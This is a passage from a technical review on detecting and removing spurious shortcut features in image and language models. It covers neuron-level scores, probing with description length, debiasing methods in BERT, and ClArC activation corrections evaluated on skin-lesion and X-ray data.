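They then divided the influence of tokens outside the main object by that of tokens inside it, using either the largest values or the averages. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

When Kang and colleagues replaced the token influences with GradCAM values, the new ratios correlated weakly at best with the old ones. Across three transformers trained in different ways, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.33 for the largest values and between −0.01 and 0.08 for the averages. In the transformer trained with ordinary labels, removing the 20 tokens that GradCAM ranked highest lowered confidence by 0.11 on average, while removing the 20 with the greatest measured influence lowered it by 0.20. This comparison is biased toward measured influence, because the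 researchers chose those tokens for their effect on confidence.

This experiment gives only indirect evidence about the neuron spurious score, because it concerns heatmaps for the output, while the score uses heatmaps for hidden units. Token removal is also a weak test, because if a patch covers nine tokens, removing one leaves eight, and the model's confidence may hardly change. Kang and colleagues have not validated either measure against known shortcuts, but the disagreement is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the transformer scores of 0.23 and 0.26 on ISIC.

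They also tested the effect of the mask by replacing boxes around the objects with closer outlines. In most cases the ratios changed by less than 0.05, but the ratio of largest values tended to rise and the ratio of averages tended to fall. An outline can exclude an influential token near the edge of an object, which affects the largest values. It also excludes background tokens that had lowered the average inside the box. The changes were sometimes much larger for objects that fill little of their box.

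Le and colleagues calculated the neuron spurious score only for the layer before the classifier, but earlier layers may detect patches more directly. Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominated the lower layers, while detectors for objects and their parts mostly appeared in higher layers. A coloured patch could therefore have clear detectors in an early layer and only mixed units in later ones. The score also does not apply to features that have no region of their own, such as an overall colour tint.

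### Units that respond to both features

A unit can get a middling score by responding weakly to everything or by responding strongly to both the core and the spurious feature. Chew and Wang (2026) studied this in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, using images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. The task was to classify the photograph, but the digit also predicted the class in 95% of the training images. Because each feature fills half of the image, differences in mask size cannot distort the comparison.

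Their simplest measure is the core activation percentage, the share of a channel's total absolute activation that falls in the half with the photograph. It uses the whole activation map, so it needs no threshold. They also define a core effect percentage, which measures responses by editing the image:

*E*_core = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with a different photograph)‖₁

*E*_spu = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with a different digit)‖₁

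core effect percentage = average of *E*_core / (*E*_core + *E*_spu) × 100.

The function *f* can stand for one channel, the layer before the classifier or the final output, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. If replacing the photograph changes a unit's activation by 3 and replacing the digit changes it by 1, the core effect percentage is 75%. The measure is a ratio, so it does not show whether the responses are strong or weak.

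In a ResNet18 trained on these images, many channels had values around 50%, meaning they responded to both features. But at individual positions within a channel, the values were often close to 0% or 100%, so the same channel responded to the digit in one place and the photograph in another. ResNet18 then averages each channel over all positions before the final classifier, which merges the two responses into a single number. If retraining the last layer reduces the weight on that number, the classifier also loses some information about the photograph.

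Chew and Wang also measured the network's final output, with both the core effect percentage and the share of a GradCAM heatmap that fell on the photograph:

| Network | Core effect | GradCAM on photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Trained with the correlation | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Last layer and final convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% | 79.6% |
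| Attention used in place of averaging | 95.2% | 95.8% |

Last-layer retraining closed almost half the gap to the network trained without the correlation when measured by the effect of editing the image, but only about an eighth when measured by GradCAM. Slight differences in data between the two baseline networks trained with the correlation are unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. Heatmaps can therefore understate how much debiasing has reduced the network's reliance on a spurious feature.

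The network in the last row learns which positions to emphasise before it combines them. On images where the digit pointed to the wrong class, its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 75.6% for last-layer retraining. When Chew and Wang used coloured digits, where the colour covers the digit, the two methods performed about equally well. This supports their explanation that averaging over positions mixes the features. It also means that separating responses by location helps only when the features are in at least partly different places.

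A layer can also spread a feature over more units without losing any information about it. Take the two-unit skin-lesion network, where *a* carries the lesion and *b* the patch, and replace them with

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2.

Both new units respond to both features, so neither detects only the patch. But the next layer can still recover *a* and *b* exactly and produce the same output as before, and a linear probe can decode the patch just as well.

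Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to the activation space of a layer with 256 units. The number of distinct concepts for which they could find a detector fell by 80%, although a network that reverses the rotation gives identical outputs. Trained networks therefore tend to align individual units with recognisable concepts, which is why overlap with a mask is informative. But if the overlap falls after debiasing, the layer may have reorganised its information about the patch without losing it.

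### Moderately active units

Keeping only the most active region can hide a weaker response to the artifact. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 on the border of a lesion and 3 on a patch, and the threshold is half the unit's maximum. The active region then excludes the patch, so the unit scores 0. The patch still raises the unit's average activation, and a large weight in the final classifier could make that increase affect the output. A unit that a patch suppresses, as in the encoded absences that Hesse and colleagues describe, can also score 0 while strongly affecting the output.

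A similar problem arises when researchers interpret a unit only from the images that activate it most. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position matched its class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

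The six images that most strongly activated the output unit for "square" all showed large squares of similar size, with no sign that position mattered. Of six images with activations close to zero, three showed other shapes on the left, where squares usually appeared in training, and two showed squares elsewhere. In these five images, the shape and its position were associated with different classes, which could explain the middling activations. The representation before the output layer also showed traces of position.

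Six images are too few to establish this, but a larger test supports it. O'Mahony and colleagues collected images with activations near zero from Waterbirds and CelebA, grouped them by their representations, and inspected the groups for signs of a shortcut. One group from CelebA contained blond people with features that the network associated with men. Retraining the last layer on balanced selections from such groups raised worst-group accuracy from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA, without labels for the spurious feature. The collected images evidently included many of the counterexamples that retraining needs.

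These experiments used output units, and O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work. A comparable test for the neuron spurious score would divide each unit's heatmap into several activation bands and measure each band's overlap with the artifact mask. If a unit had no overlap in its most active region but high overlap in a middle band, that would be a reason to test its response to the patch directly.

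## Evidence from layer-wise probes

A layer can spread information about a patch over so many units that no single unit clearly overlaps with the artifact mask. A probe avoids this problem because it combines all the activations in a layer. Researchers can train one probe per layer, before and after debiasing, to test whether and how easily the patch can be decoded from each layer.

### How to probe a debiased network

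The procedure has three steps:

1. Assemble images in which the presence of a patch is independent of the diagnosis.
2. Train a probe for patches on every layer of the frozen network, then measure its accuracy on new images.
3. Repeat the measurement on the network before debiasing, on an untrained network of the same design, and with shuffled patch labels.

If patches are correlated with the diagnosis in the probe's images, the probe can use the diagnosis to predict patches. In the ISIC training images that Le and colleagues used, every image with a patch is benign, while 20% of those without one are malignant. Suppose a layer encodes only the diagnosis, and half of the probe's images contain patches. A probe that answers "patch" for every benign lesion is right about all the images with patches and 20% of the others. Its accuracy is 60%, although the layer does not respond to patches. Probing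 only benign images prevents this. Pasting patches at random onto lesions of both classes is safer, because it also breaks any link between patches and other properties, such as the camera.

Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can decode before the network learns anything. Random weights scramble the input but don't necessarily destroy the information in it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) found that sentence length was easier to decode from the language model BERT before training than after it. A vivid patch could likewise be decodable from an untrained network.

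Training a probe on shuffled labels tests how much it can memorise. The last layer of a ResNet18 has 512 units, so a linear probe can almost always fit any labels for 500 images. High accuracy on the probe's own training images is therefore weak evidence that the layer encodes a feature. A probe trained on shuffled labels should perform at chance on new images.

### Description length

Accuracy can miss a change in how easily a probe finds the patch. Two networks may both allow 99% accuracy, but one probe may need 300 labelled images to reach it and the other 1,000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference as the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations:

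1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. With two classes, each label costs one bit.
2. The sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident error costs a lot.
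4. Both sides retrain on the larger set of labels and repeat until the sender has transmitted them all.

The total is

L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*_θᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where *K* is the number of classes and θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first *t*ᵢ labels. Dividing the cost without any probe by L gives the compression. A higher compression means that the feature is easier to decode.

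Suppose there are 10,000 images, half of them with patches. Encoding the labels takes 10,000 bits without a probe. If it takes 2,000 bits with a probe on the activations from before debiasing and 1,250 bits with a probe on those from after, compression has risen from 5 to 8. Debiasing has made the patch easier to decode, even if the probe's final accuracy is the same. For example, if each label takes one bit to encode until the probe has learned to find patches and 0.1 bits from then on, the probe needed about 1,110 labels to learn this before debiasing and about 280 after.

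### Debiased language models

Mendelson and Belinkov found this kind of increase in BERT. They fine-tuned it on two collections of sentence pairs for natural-language inference, SNLI and MultiNLI, and on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim. They probed for three known shortcuts:

- Negation: the second sentence, or the claim, contains one of 27 negation words.
- Overlap: every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.
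- Subsequence: the second sentence is a subsequence of the first.

All the debiasing methods used a weak model that had learned the shortcut. Debiased focal loss gives less weight to training examples that the weak model answers correctly with confidence. Product of experts combines the predictions of the weak and main models during training, so that learning what the weak model already provides does less to reduce the main model's loss. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to match another network's predictions, but with less confidence on examples that are easy for the weak model.

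The researchers trained linear probes on the vector that BERT passes to its final classifier. The table shows some of their results for word overlap in MultiNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the model's accuracy on pairs where the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Network | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
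|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned, no debiasing | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

On this dataset, every debiasing method improved accuracy on misleading pairs and made overlap easier to decode. Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised compression from 1.9 to 3.2, and debiasing raised it further.

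The absolute compression values look too high. At best, a well-calibrated probe with 60% accuracy would be certain of a fifth of the labels and guess the rest, which gives a compression of 1.25. The untrained network reaches 1.4. The figures would make sense if the researchers had measured the code length without a probe in bits and the code length with one in natural-logarithm units. That would multiply every compression by about 1.44, so the comparisons between networks would still hold.

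The pattern was weaker on SNLI and FEVER. On SNLI, two debiased models improved on misleading pairs while overlap became slightly harder to decode, with compression falling from 4.6 to 4.2 in one model and 4.1 in the other. Predictions can therefore improve without the shortcut becoming more decodable. On FEVER, compression for negation rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31.

Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated each model's gain in robustness with its compression, for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Six correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each covers only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level. A test within a single method is more convincing. As they raised γ, the strength setting of debiased focal loss, from 1 to 4 on MultiNLI, overlap and subsequences became easier to decode.

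The increase also seems specific to the shortcuts. For nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, the debiased models generally differed little from the ordinary fine-tuned one.

### Why debiasing might make a shortcut easier to decode

Mendelson and Belinkov suggest that information about the shortcut may help a model to generalise, but they do not test a mechanism. The loss functions themselves point to one. Debiased focal loss is

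L = −(1/*N*) Σ (1 − *p*_b)^γ log *p*_m,

where *p*_b and *p*_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct answer.

In a simplified task with two answers, "implied" and "not implied", suppose the meaning of a set of sentence pairs makes "implied" correct 90% of the time, whether or not the words overlap. The weak model gives "implied" a probability of 0.8 if the words overlap and 0.5 if they do not. For overlapping pairs, the loss multiplies the implied examples by 0.2^γ and the others by 0.8^γ, so the loss is lowest when the main model's odds of "implied" are 9 × (0.2/0.8)^γ. For pairs without overlap, the weights are equal, so the best odds stay at 9.

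| γ | Best probability of "implied", overlap | Best probability of "implied", no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no debiasing) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The main model can ignore overlap here when trained without debiasing, but with debiasing it can reach the lowest loss only by encoding overlap and counting it against "implied". This incentive grows with γ, which matches the effect of γ in the experiment. With two answers, product of experts leads to the same probabilities as γ = 1.

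The incentive exists only if the sentences' meaning sometimes leaves the answer uncertain. Otherwise, the weights would not change the best prediction. The calculation therefore shows why overlap could become more decodable, but it does not show that this happened in BERT.

The gains in robustness may come from using the shortcut in reverse. A model that treats overlap as evidence against "implied" does well on misleading pairs, because the right answer for all of them is "not implied". To detect this, researchers would need to check accuracy on overlapping pairs where the first sentence does imply the second.

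### Switching to another shortcut

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) measured reliance directly by comparing a model's predictions with the answers a shortcut suggests. A value of 1 means the model always follows the shortcut, 0.5 means no reliance, and anything lower means the model uses it in reverse. They trained BERT on six artificial tasks, each with two planted shortcuts, one a particular word or number and the other a match between parts of the two inputs. Debiasing targeted only the word or number.

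Debiasing largely succeeded on that shortcut. Product of experts and reweighting, which resembles debiased focal loss at γ = 1, both reduced reliance from 0.85–0.99 to 0.47–0.50. Strong overcorrection is therefore not inevitable, although these tests did not cover higher values of γ. Confidence regularisation overcorrected more on one task, reducing reliance to 0.42.

Reliance on the untargeted shortcut changed as follows:

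| Task | No debiasing | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Compare two sums | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Check divisibility | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Recognise synonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Apply "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Resolve pronouns | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

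Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the other shortcut in every task, sometimes so much that the model followed it almost always. Confidence regularisation increased that reliance in three tasks and reduced it in three. Accuracy rarely improved on test data without either shortcut, and it stayed close to chance on the divisibility and pronoun tasks.

A probe for the targeted word would not reveal this switch to another spurious feature. If a skin-lesion network no longer encodes patches, researchers should therefore also probe for rulers, surgical ink and any other artifact labeled in the dataset. If rulers have become easier to decode after debiasing, the network still might not use them, and whether it does would need a separate test.

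### Restoring the bias by retraining the classifier

A feature that is still decodable after debiasing can regain its influence when another team refits the final classifier, as in the two-unit skin-lesion network. Gonen and Goldberg argue in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that debiasing methods for word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, cover up gender bias without removing it. Mendelson and Belinkov cite the paper as a parallel to their result.

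*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad et al., 2022) compares language models fine-tuned with and without gender debiasing, measuring bias in their predictions and probing their representations for gender. In some models, the predictions showed little bias but gender was still easy to extract from the representations. Retraining the classification layer could then restore the bias, so Orgad and colleagues call this kind of debiasing superficial.

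Orgad and colleagues' test is useful because it predicts behaviour from the probe's result. If the feature remains easy to decode, a new classifier trained on biased data may use it again.

### Decodability from layer to layer

The BERT probes covered only the final representation, so they cannot show where in the network overlap becomes decodable. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) compared successive blocks of layers in image networks. It studied traces of JPEG compression, which are largely invisible to people but can act as a shortcut if images of one class tend to have the same compression settings. These traces are not confined to one region of the image, so a unit-mask overlap score could not measure them. For the probe data, the researchers assigned compression settings at random so that the settings would be independent of image content.

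One ResNet50 was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and another on a version where compression strongly predicted the class. In both networks, compression was already easy to decode after two of the five blocks, and easier still after the third. In the deeper blocks, it became harder to decode in the ordinary network but kept getting easier in the biased one.

A probe on the early blocks alone would therefore find little difference between a network that relies on compression and one that mostly ignores it. Probes on deeper blocks distinguish the two better. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images whose compression was unrelated to the class, probes on its final representation performed close to chance. A network trained without the correlation is a helpful baseline for comparison with a debiased one.

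The rise after the third block also shows that a probe's accuracy does not measure how much information a layer contains. Each block computes its output from the previous block's output, so it cannot add information about the image, but it can make the existing information easier for a linear probe to decode.

The researchers tried two ways to weaken the shortcut in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. The first blurred training images, altered their colours and converted some to greyscale. The second added a linear layer after training, optimised partly to stop a probe from detecting compression. They measured how well a probe could decode compression from the final representation and how much compression interfered with recognising objects. To measure interference, they classified each test image by its nearest neighbours in the representation. They then compared accuracy when images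 of the same class had the same compression as the test image with accuracy when images of other classes had it. The difference is zero if compression has no effect.

| Change to the network | Compression decoded | Interference (points) | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 78.2% |
| Altered training images | 30.7% | 1.4 | 77.3% |
| Added linear layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 77.2% |
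| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 76.5% |

With six compression levels, chance accuracy is about 17%. Together, the two methods removed 89% of the interference but only about 61% of the probe's advantage over chance. The probe could still decode compression when it had almost stopped affecting which images counted as similar. This is good evidence that a feature can remain decodable in a large network after losing most of its influence, although the test used nearest neighbours instead of the network's own classifier.

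If a linear layer is invertible, a linear probe placed after it can in principle match one placed before it, because the probe's weights can undo the layer. The fall from 37.3% to 31.2% across the linear layer therefore means either that the layer deleted some directions or that it made them too small for ordinary probe training to recover. Rescaling the activations before probing would help to distinguish these cases.

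Targeting compression also made resizing, another invisible trace, harder to decode, whereas models in Ravichander and colleagues' tasks switched from one shortcut to another. The results probably differ because compression and resizing leave similar fine-grained traces, so suppressing one weakens the other. The shortcuts in Ravichander and colleagues' tasks, a planted word and a match between two inputs, have little in common.

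A network may also encode a spurious feature before it trains on the biased dataset. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a linear classifier can predict both the type of bird and the background well from the final representations of frozen image networks that had never trained on Waterbirds. A successful background probe on a debiased network may therefore reflect the network's pretraining, so the pretrained network is another useful baseline.

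Information about the bird and the background was partly mixed. In a ResNet-50, a final classifier fitted to the whole representation had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 units that responded most to the bird relative to the background raised it to 67.7%. Using a linear transformation to separate bird from background first raised it to 78.7%. Darbinyan and colleagues had to balance the groups to learn this transformation, because bird and background are correlated in the original training data.

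### When a probe uses the wrong feature

The main objection to probes is that, because of that correlation, they may use the core feature even when they do not need it. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen with the maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches this classifier if the data are linearly separable and training continues indefinitely.

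For a patch probe, the proof makes these assumptions:

- The layer is frozen, its activations are centred on zero, and different units carry the patch and the core feature.
- The patch units alone are enough for a linear classifier to find every patch.
- Take a probe that uses only the patch units, and consider the images closest to its boundary. Among these images, the core feature also separates those with patches from those without.

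Suppose a probe that uses only the patch units is given a little weight on the core feature. By the last assumption, this moves the closest images further from the boundary. Other images may move closer, but they started further away, so a small enough change does not bring them to the old minimum distance. The new probe therefore has a wider margin, so the probe that ignores the core feature cannot be the maximum-margin probe.

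For example, in the two-unit network, *a* is again +1 for a benign lesion and −1 for a malignant one. The sign of *b* still shows whether there is a patch, but *b* can now be weak (±1) or strong (±3).

| Image | *a* | *b* | Distance from boundary, using *b* only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benign, faint patch | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| malignant, no patch, weak signal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
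| malignant, vivid patch | −1 | +3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| benign, no patch, strong signal | +1 | −3 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes find every patch. But equal weights give the wider margin, so half of the probe's weight goes to the diagnosis.

Patches and diagnoses are independent in this example, since each combination appears once. Balancing the four groups is therefore not always enough, because the strength of the patch signal must also be unrelated to the diagnosis. If faint and vivid patches appeared equally on benign and malignant lesions, the set would include a malignant lesion with a faint patch, which equal weights would place on the boundary. The widest margin would then come from using *b* alone. Pasting the same patches at random onto both kinds of lesion makes this outcome much more likely.

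The proof concerns the probe's weights, so it does not show that a probe can succeed when the patch is absent from a layer. But this can happen when the spurious feature is correlated with the label. If the two agree in 90% of the probe's data, a probe for the spurious feature can reach 90% accuracy using only the core feature. Kumar and colleagues saw this limit in adversarial training on natural-language inference, where the accuracy of a probe for negation levelled off in line with the correlation between negation and the label instead of falling to 50%.

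### Controls that answer the objection

Mendelson and Belinkov balanced their data for each language shortcut but not for the task label, so their probes could have used the label. They found the same trends when they repeated the analysis separately for each label, which makes it unlikely that a correlation with the label explains their main result. However, they do not give the figures for this repeated analysis.

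Kumar and colleagues offer a way to measure how far a probe depends on the core feature. They train a clean probe on data with only one task label, then compare both probes on the groups where the usual correlation fails:

spuriousness score = |1 − accuracy of the probe / accuracy of the clean probe|.

Suppose that on malignant lesions with patches and benign lesions without them, the ordinary patch probe is 60% accurate and the clean probe is 90% accurate. The score is |1 − 60/90| = 0.33, so the ordinary probe's results should be interpreted with caution. A score near zero suggests that the ordinary probe relies little on the diagnosis. In ISIC, this test requires pasted patches.

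For a stricter check, a researcher can train a probe, freeze it, and apply it to images of the same lesion with and without a patch. The diagnosis is the same in both images, so if the probe's output changes, the layer must respond to the edit. This fits Kumar and colleagues' definition, under which a feature derives from a concept if it changes when the concept changes in the input. Pasting in ordinary skin, as in the earlier control, shows whether the probe detects patches or only signs of editing.

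These controls can show that a layer encodes the patch, and comparing description lengths can show whether debiasing made the patch easier or harder to decode. Neither method tests whether the network's output depends on the patch.

### When a probe finds nothing

A linear probe can perform at chance even when a layer still encodes the patch, as the earlier examples of the two matching units and Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder illustrate. A more flexible probe can find what a linear one misses, but a large enough probe could find patches even in the raw pixels, so its success may come more from its own computation than from anything the network has learned. Running the same probe on an untrained network tests for this. If it does equally well there, its accuracy on the debiased network is weak evidence about what training or debiasing did.

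A probe can also miss a weak signal. Suppose debiasing divides the patch unit's activation by 1,000 and leaves everything else unchanged. A probe with a penalty on large weights may perform near chance, because it would need a weight 1,000 times larger to detect the patch. The next layer could still have such a weight, or learn one during later fine-tuning. Rescaling each unit to the same spread before training the probe makes the patch detectable again, unless noise of similar size obscures the signal.

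## Interventions inside the network

A researcher can test whether later layers use what a probe finds by editing the activations at one layer, keeping the image fixed, and recording how the output changes. Some debiasing methods make such an edit permanent, while others train the later layers not to respond to it. Both approaches work only if the edit matches the change the artifact causes in the activations.

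### Fitting a concept direction

There are two common ways to find the direction that stands for an artifact. Anders and colleagues use the weights of a linear probe. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call these weights a filter and recommend a pattern instead:

*h* = Σ (*a*(*x*) − *ā*)(*t* − *t̄*).

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation vector for image *x*, *t* is 1 if the image contains the artifact and 0 if not, and bars denote averages. The resulting vector points from the average activation without the artifact to the average activation with it.

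The two directions differ when units share variation unrelated to the feature. Suppose a patch raises unit *p* by 1 and does not change unit *q*, while lighting affects both, giving each a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The pattern is (1, 0), but a classifier detects patches better with weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of *q* cancels the lighting. These weights point 39° away from the pattern, so removing their direction leaves 62% of the pattern's length.

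In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) added artifacts to images and compared the resulting change in activations with the fitted directions. In VGG16, the pattern-based direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while classifier-based directions stayed below 0.6. Projecting out a direction with a cosine of 0.9 still leaves 44% of the length of the change, and a cosine of 0.6 leaves 80%. The match was worse for individual images, partly because some artifacts, such as a black timestamp on a dark background, hardly altered the picture.

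A poorly fitted direction can also make a test of reliance misleading. For example, an artifact that shifts activations along (1, 1) does not change the score of a classifier with weights (1, −1), because the effects of the two coordinates cancel. But if the fitted direction is (1, 0.5), adding it to the activations raises the score by 0.5, and the test wrongly indicates that the classifier relies on the artifact.

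### The ClArC methods

Anders and colleagues use concept directions in a family of methods called class artifact compensation, or ClArC. Let *v* be the concept direction scaled to length 1. Their projective version, P-ClArC, inserts this step after the chosen layer:

*a*′ = *a* − (*v*·*a*)*v* + (*v*·*z*)*v*.

The reference point *z* is the average activation of images without the artifact. Every image then has the same value along *v*, and the method requires no training. It assumes that all other concepts lie at right angles to *v*.

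The choice of *z* matters too. In the two-unit skin-lesion network with weights (1, 3), images without a patch have *b* = −1. Setting *b* to −1 everywhere gives benign lesions a score of −2 and malignant ones −4, so the network classifies every lesion as malignant. Anders and colleagues note that *z* can instead be the average of all images in the affected class. If half the benign lesions have patches, this sets *b* to 0, and the scores become +1 for benign lesions and −1 for malignant ones.

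The augmentative version, A-ClArC, uses the same formula but takes *z* from images with the artifact. It applies the step to randomly chosen training images of every class while fine-tuning the later layers.

Dreyer and colleagues introduced RR-ClArC, which penalises the slope of the output along the direction:

L_RR = (∇ₐ[*m*·*f̃*(*a*(*x*))]·*h*)².

The function *f̃* is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and *m* gives each class output a weight. If all the weights are 1, slopes of +3 and −3 for two classes cancel. Drawing each weight at random as +1 or −1 prevents this, because the average penalty then equals the sum of the squared slopes.

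The weights can also restrict the correction to one class. In an ImageNet experiment, a timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but related features are valid evidence for a digital clock. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on such classes, while RR-ClArC preserved it when the penalty covered only "tench".

RR-ClArC and A-ClArC both train only the layers after the chosen one. RR-ClArC freezes the chosen layer and those before it because *h* would otherwise go out of date. A patch therefore stays exactly as decodable from the chosen layer as before, however well either method works. P-ClArC does change what the later layers receive.

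### Accuracy and sensitivity after correction

Dreyer and colleagues compared these methods on skin lesions from ISIC 2019, using an artifact that covers the whole image. They hid a message that people can hardly see in the least significant bits of the pixel values in one class of training images. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on copies that all contained the message.

They also computed a sensitivity score called TCAV, the share of images with the artifact for which the output's slope along *h* is positive. A value of 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. Each cell below lists clean accuracy, accuracy with the artifact, and TCAV.

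| Correction | VGG16 | ResNet18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2%, 34.9%, 0.84 | 81.8%, 56.8%, 1.00 | 84.2%, 62.9%, 1.00 |
| Ross and colleagues' attribution penalty | 76.7%, 42.8%, 0.72 | 78.7%, 61.1%, 1.00 | 83.1%, 68.7%, 0.85 |
| P-ClArC | 75.1%, 49.0%, 0.77 | 60.8%, 59.9%, 1.00 | 19.7%, 29.6%, 1.00 |
| A-ClArC | 75.2%, 49.5%, 0.65 | 77.1%, 65.0%, 0.98 | 77.7%, 72.8%, 0.68 |
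| RR-ClArC | 74.3%, 57.0%, 0.49 | 78.5%, 71.2%, 0.76 | 78.7%, 75.6%, 0.54 |

RR-ClArC did best on images with the artifact in all three networks, but it lowered performance on clean images by 2 to 6 points. The attribution penalty helped less, as we would expect, because a mask for this artifact has to cover the entire image, including the lesion.

After RR-ClArC, the sensitivity scores and the accuracies give opposite rankings of how much VGG16 and ResNet18 still relied on the artifact. In VGG16, TCAV was 0.49, almost exactly the ideal 0.5, yet adding the artifact still lowered accuracy by 17 points. In ResNet18, TCAV was 0.76, but accuracy fell by only 7 points. TCAV counts the signs of slopes and ignores their size, so it can be 0.5 even when the artifact has large positive and negative effects. It also tests the same direction that RR-ClArC penalises, so it misses any effect of the artifact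 along other directions. Some of the remaining drop may come from damage to the image, since the message overwrites up to three bits of each pixel value.

The edited network's output cannot depend on the component that P-ClArC overwrites, so the TCAV of 1.00 presumably describes the unchanged layers after the projection. EfficientNet-B0's drop to 19.7% on clean images suggests that the direction also carried information about lesions, or that the reference point was badly placed.

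Correction was more nearly complete for an easier artifact. When Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays from one age group, VGG16 estimated age correctly in 78.8% of clean images and 49.8% of brightened ones. After RR-ClArC, the figures were 78.8% and 77.7%. P-ClArC, which involves no training of its own, did almost as well, at 78.9% and 77.4%.

### How the direction and the layer change the result

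Pahde and colleagues tested whether a more accurate direction improves RR-ClArC. They inserted a timestamp into 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, then corrected each network with either a pattern or a classifier-based direction. The pattern, which is the more accurate direction, removed more of the shortcut in ResNet18. It raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with 59% for the weights of a support vector machine. But it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, compared with 82% for the support vector machine.

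In VGG16, the share of layer-wise relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 55% with the support vector machine. In ResNet18, accuracy on timestamped images rose by 19 points with the pattern, but the share fell only from 30% to 28%, so the attribution map would have given a poor estimate of the improvement.

For real band-aids in ISIC, correction left ResNet18's accuracy on images with a band-aid unchanged at 79%. The uncorrected network scored 84% on clean images, so it relied little on band-aids to begin with. The researchers also had to cut out and paste the band-aids using automatically estimated masks, which can introduce errors.

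The best layer to edit depends on the artifact, because colours tend to have clear detectors in earlier layers than objects do, as Bau and colleagues found. Pahde and colleagues found that, in VGG16, correcting with the pattern worked better in layers near the output for both a timestamp and a change in brightness. Editing a late layer leaves fewer layers after it that could recover the artifact, but core and spurious features may already share directions by then. Dreyer and colleagues leave open which layer is best.

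In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found that the best layer to take a direction from sometimes depends on whether the direction is used to find affected images or to locate the artifact within them. Directions from late layers identified X-rays with pacemakers, while those from early layers failed to. For locating artifacts, middle layers worked better for timestamps and earlier layers for the black circle that a microscope leaves around a lesion.

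The same study measured how much projection damages clean images. It compared P-ClArC with a reactive version that edits the activations only when they suggest the artifact is present. The table shows results for ResNet50 with three inserted artifacts: a microscope circle on skin lesions, a timestamp on images of the digestive tract, and increased brightness on chest X-rays. Each cell lists the results in that order. The last column gives TCAV's distance from 0.5.

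| Correction | Clean accuracy | Relevance on artifact | Remaining sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR-ClArC | 86%, 97%, 82% | 42%, 34%, – | 0.00, 0.07, 0.00 |
| P-ClArC | 82%, 83%, 72% | 44%, 18%, – | 0.07, 0.11, 0.30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87%, 97%, 81% | 42%, 19%, – | 0.07, 0.11, 0.30 |

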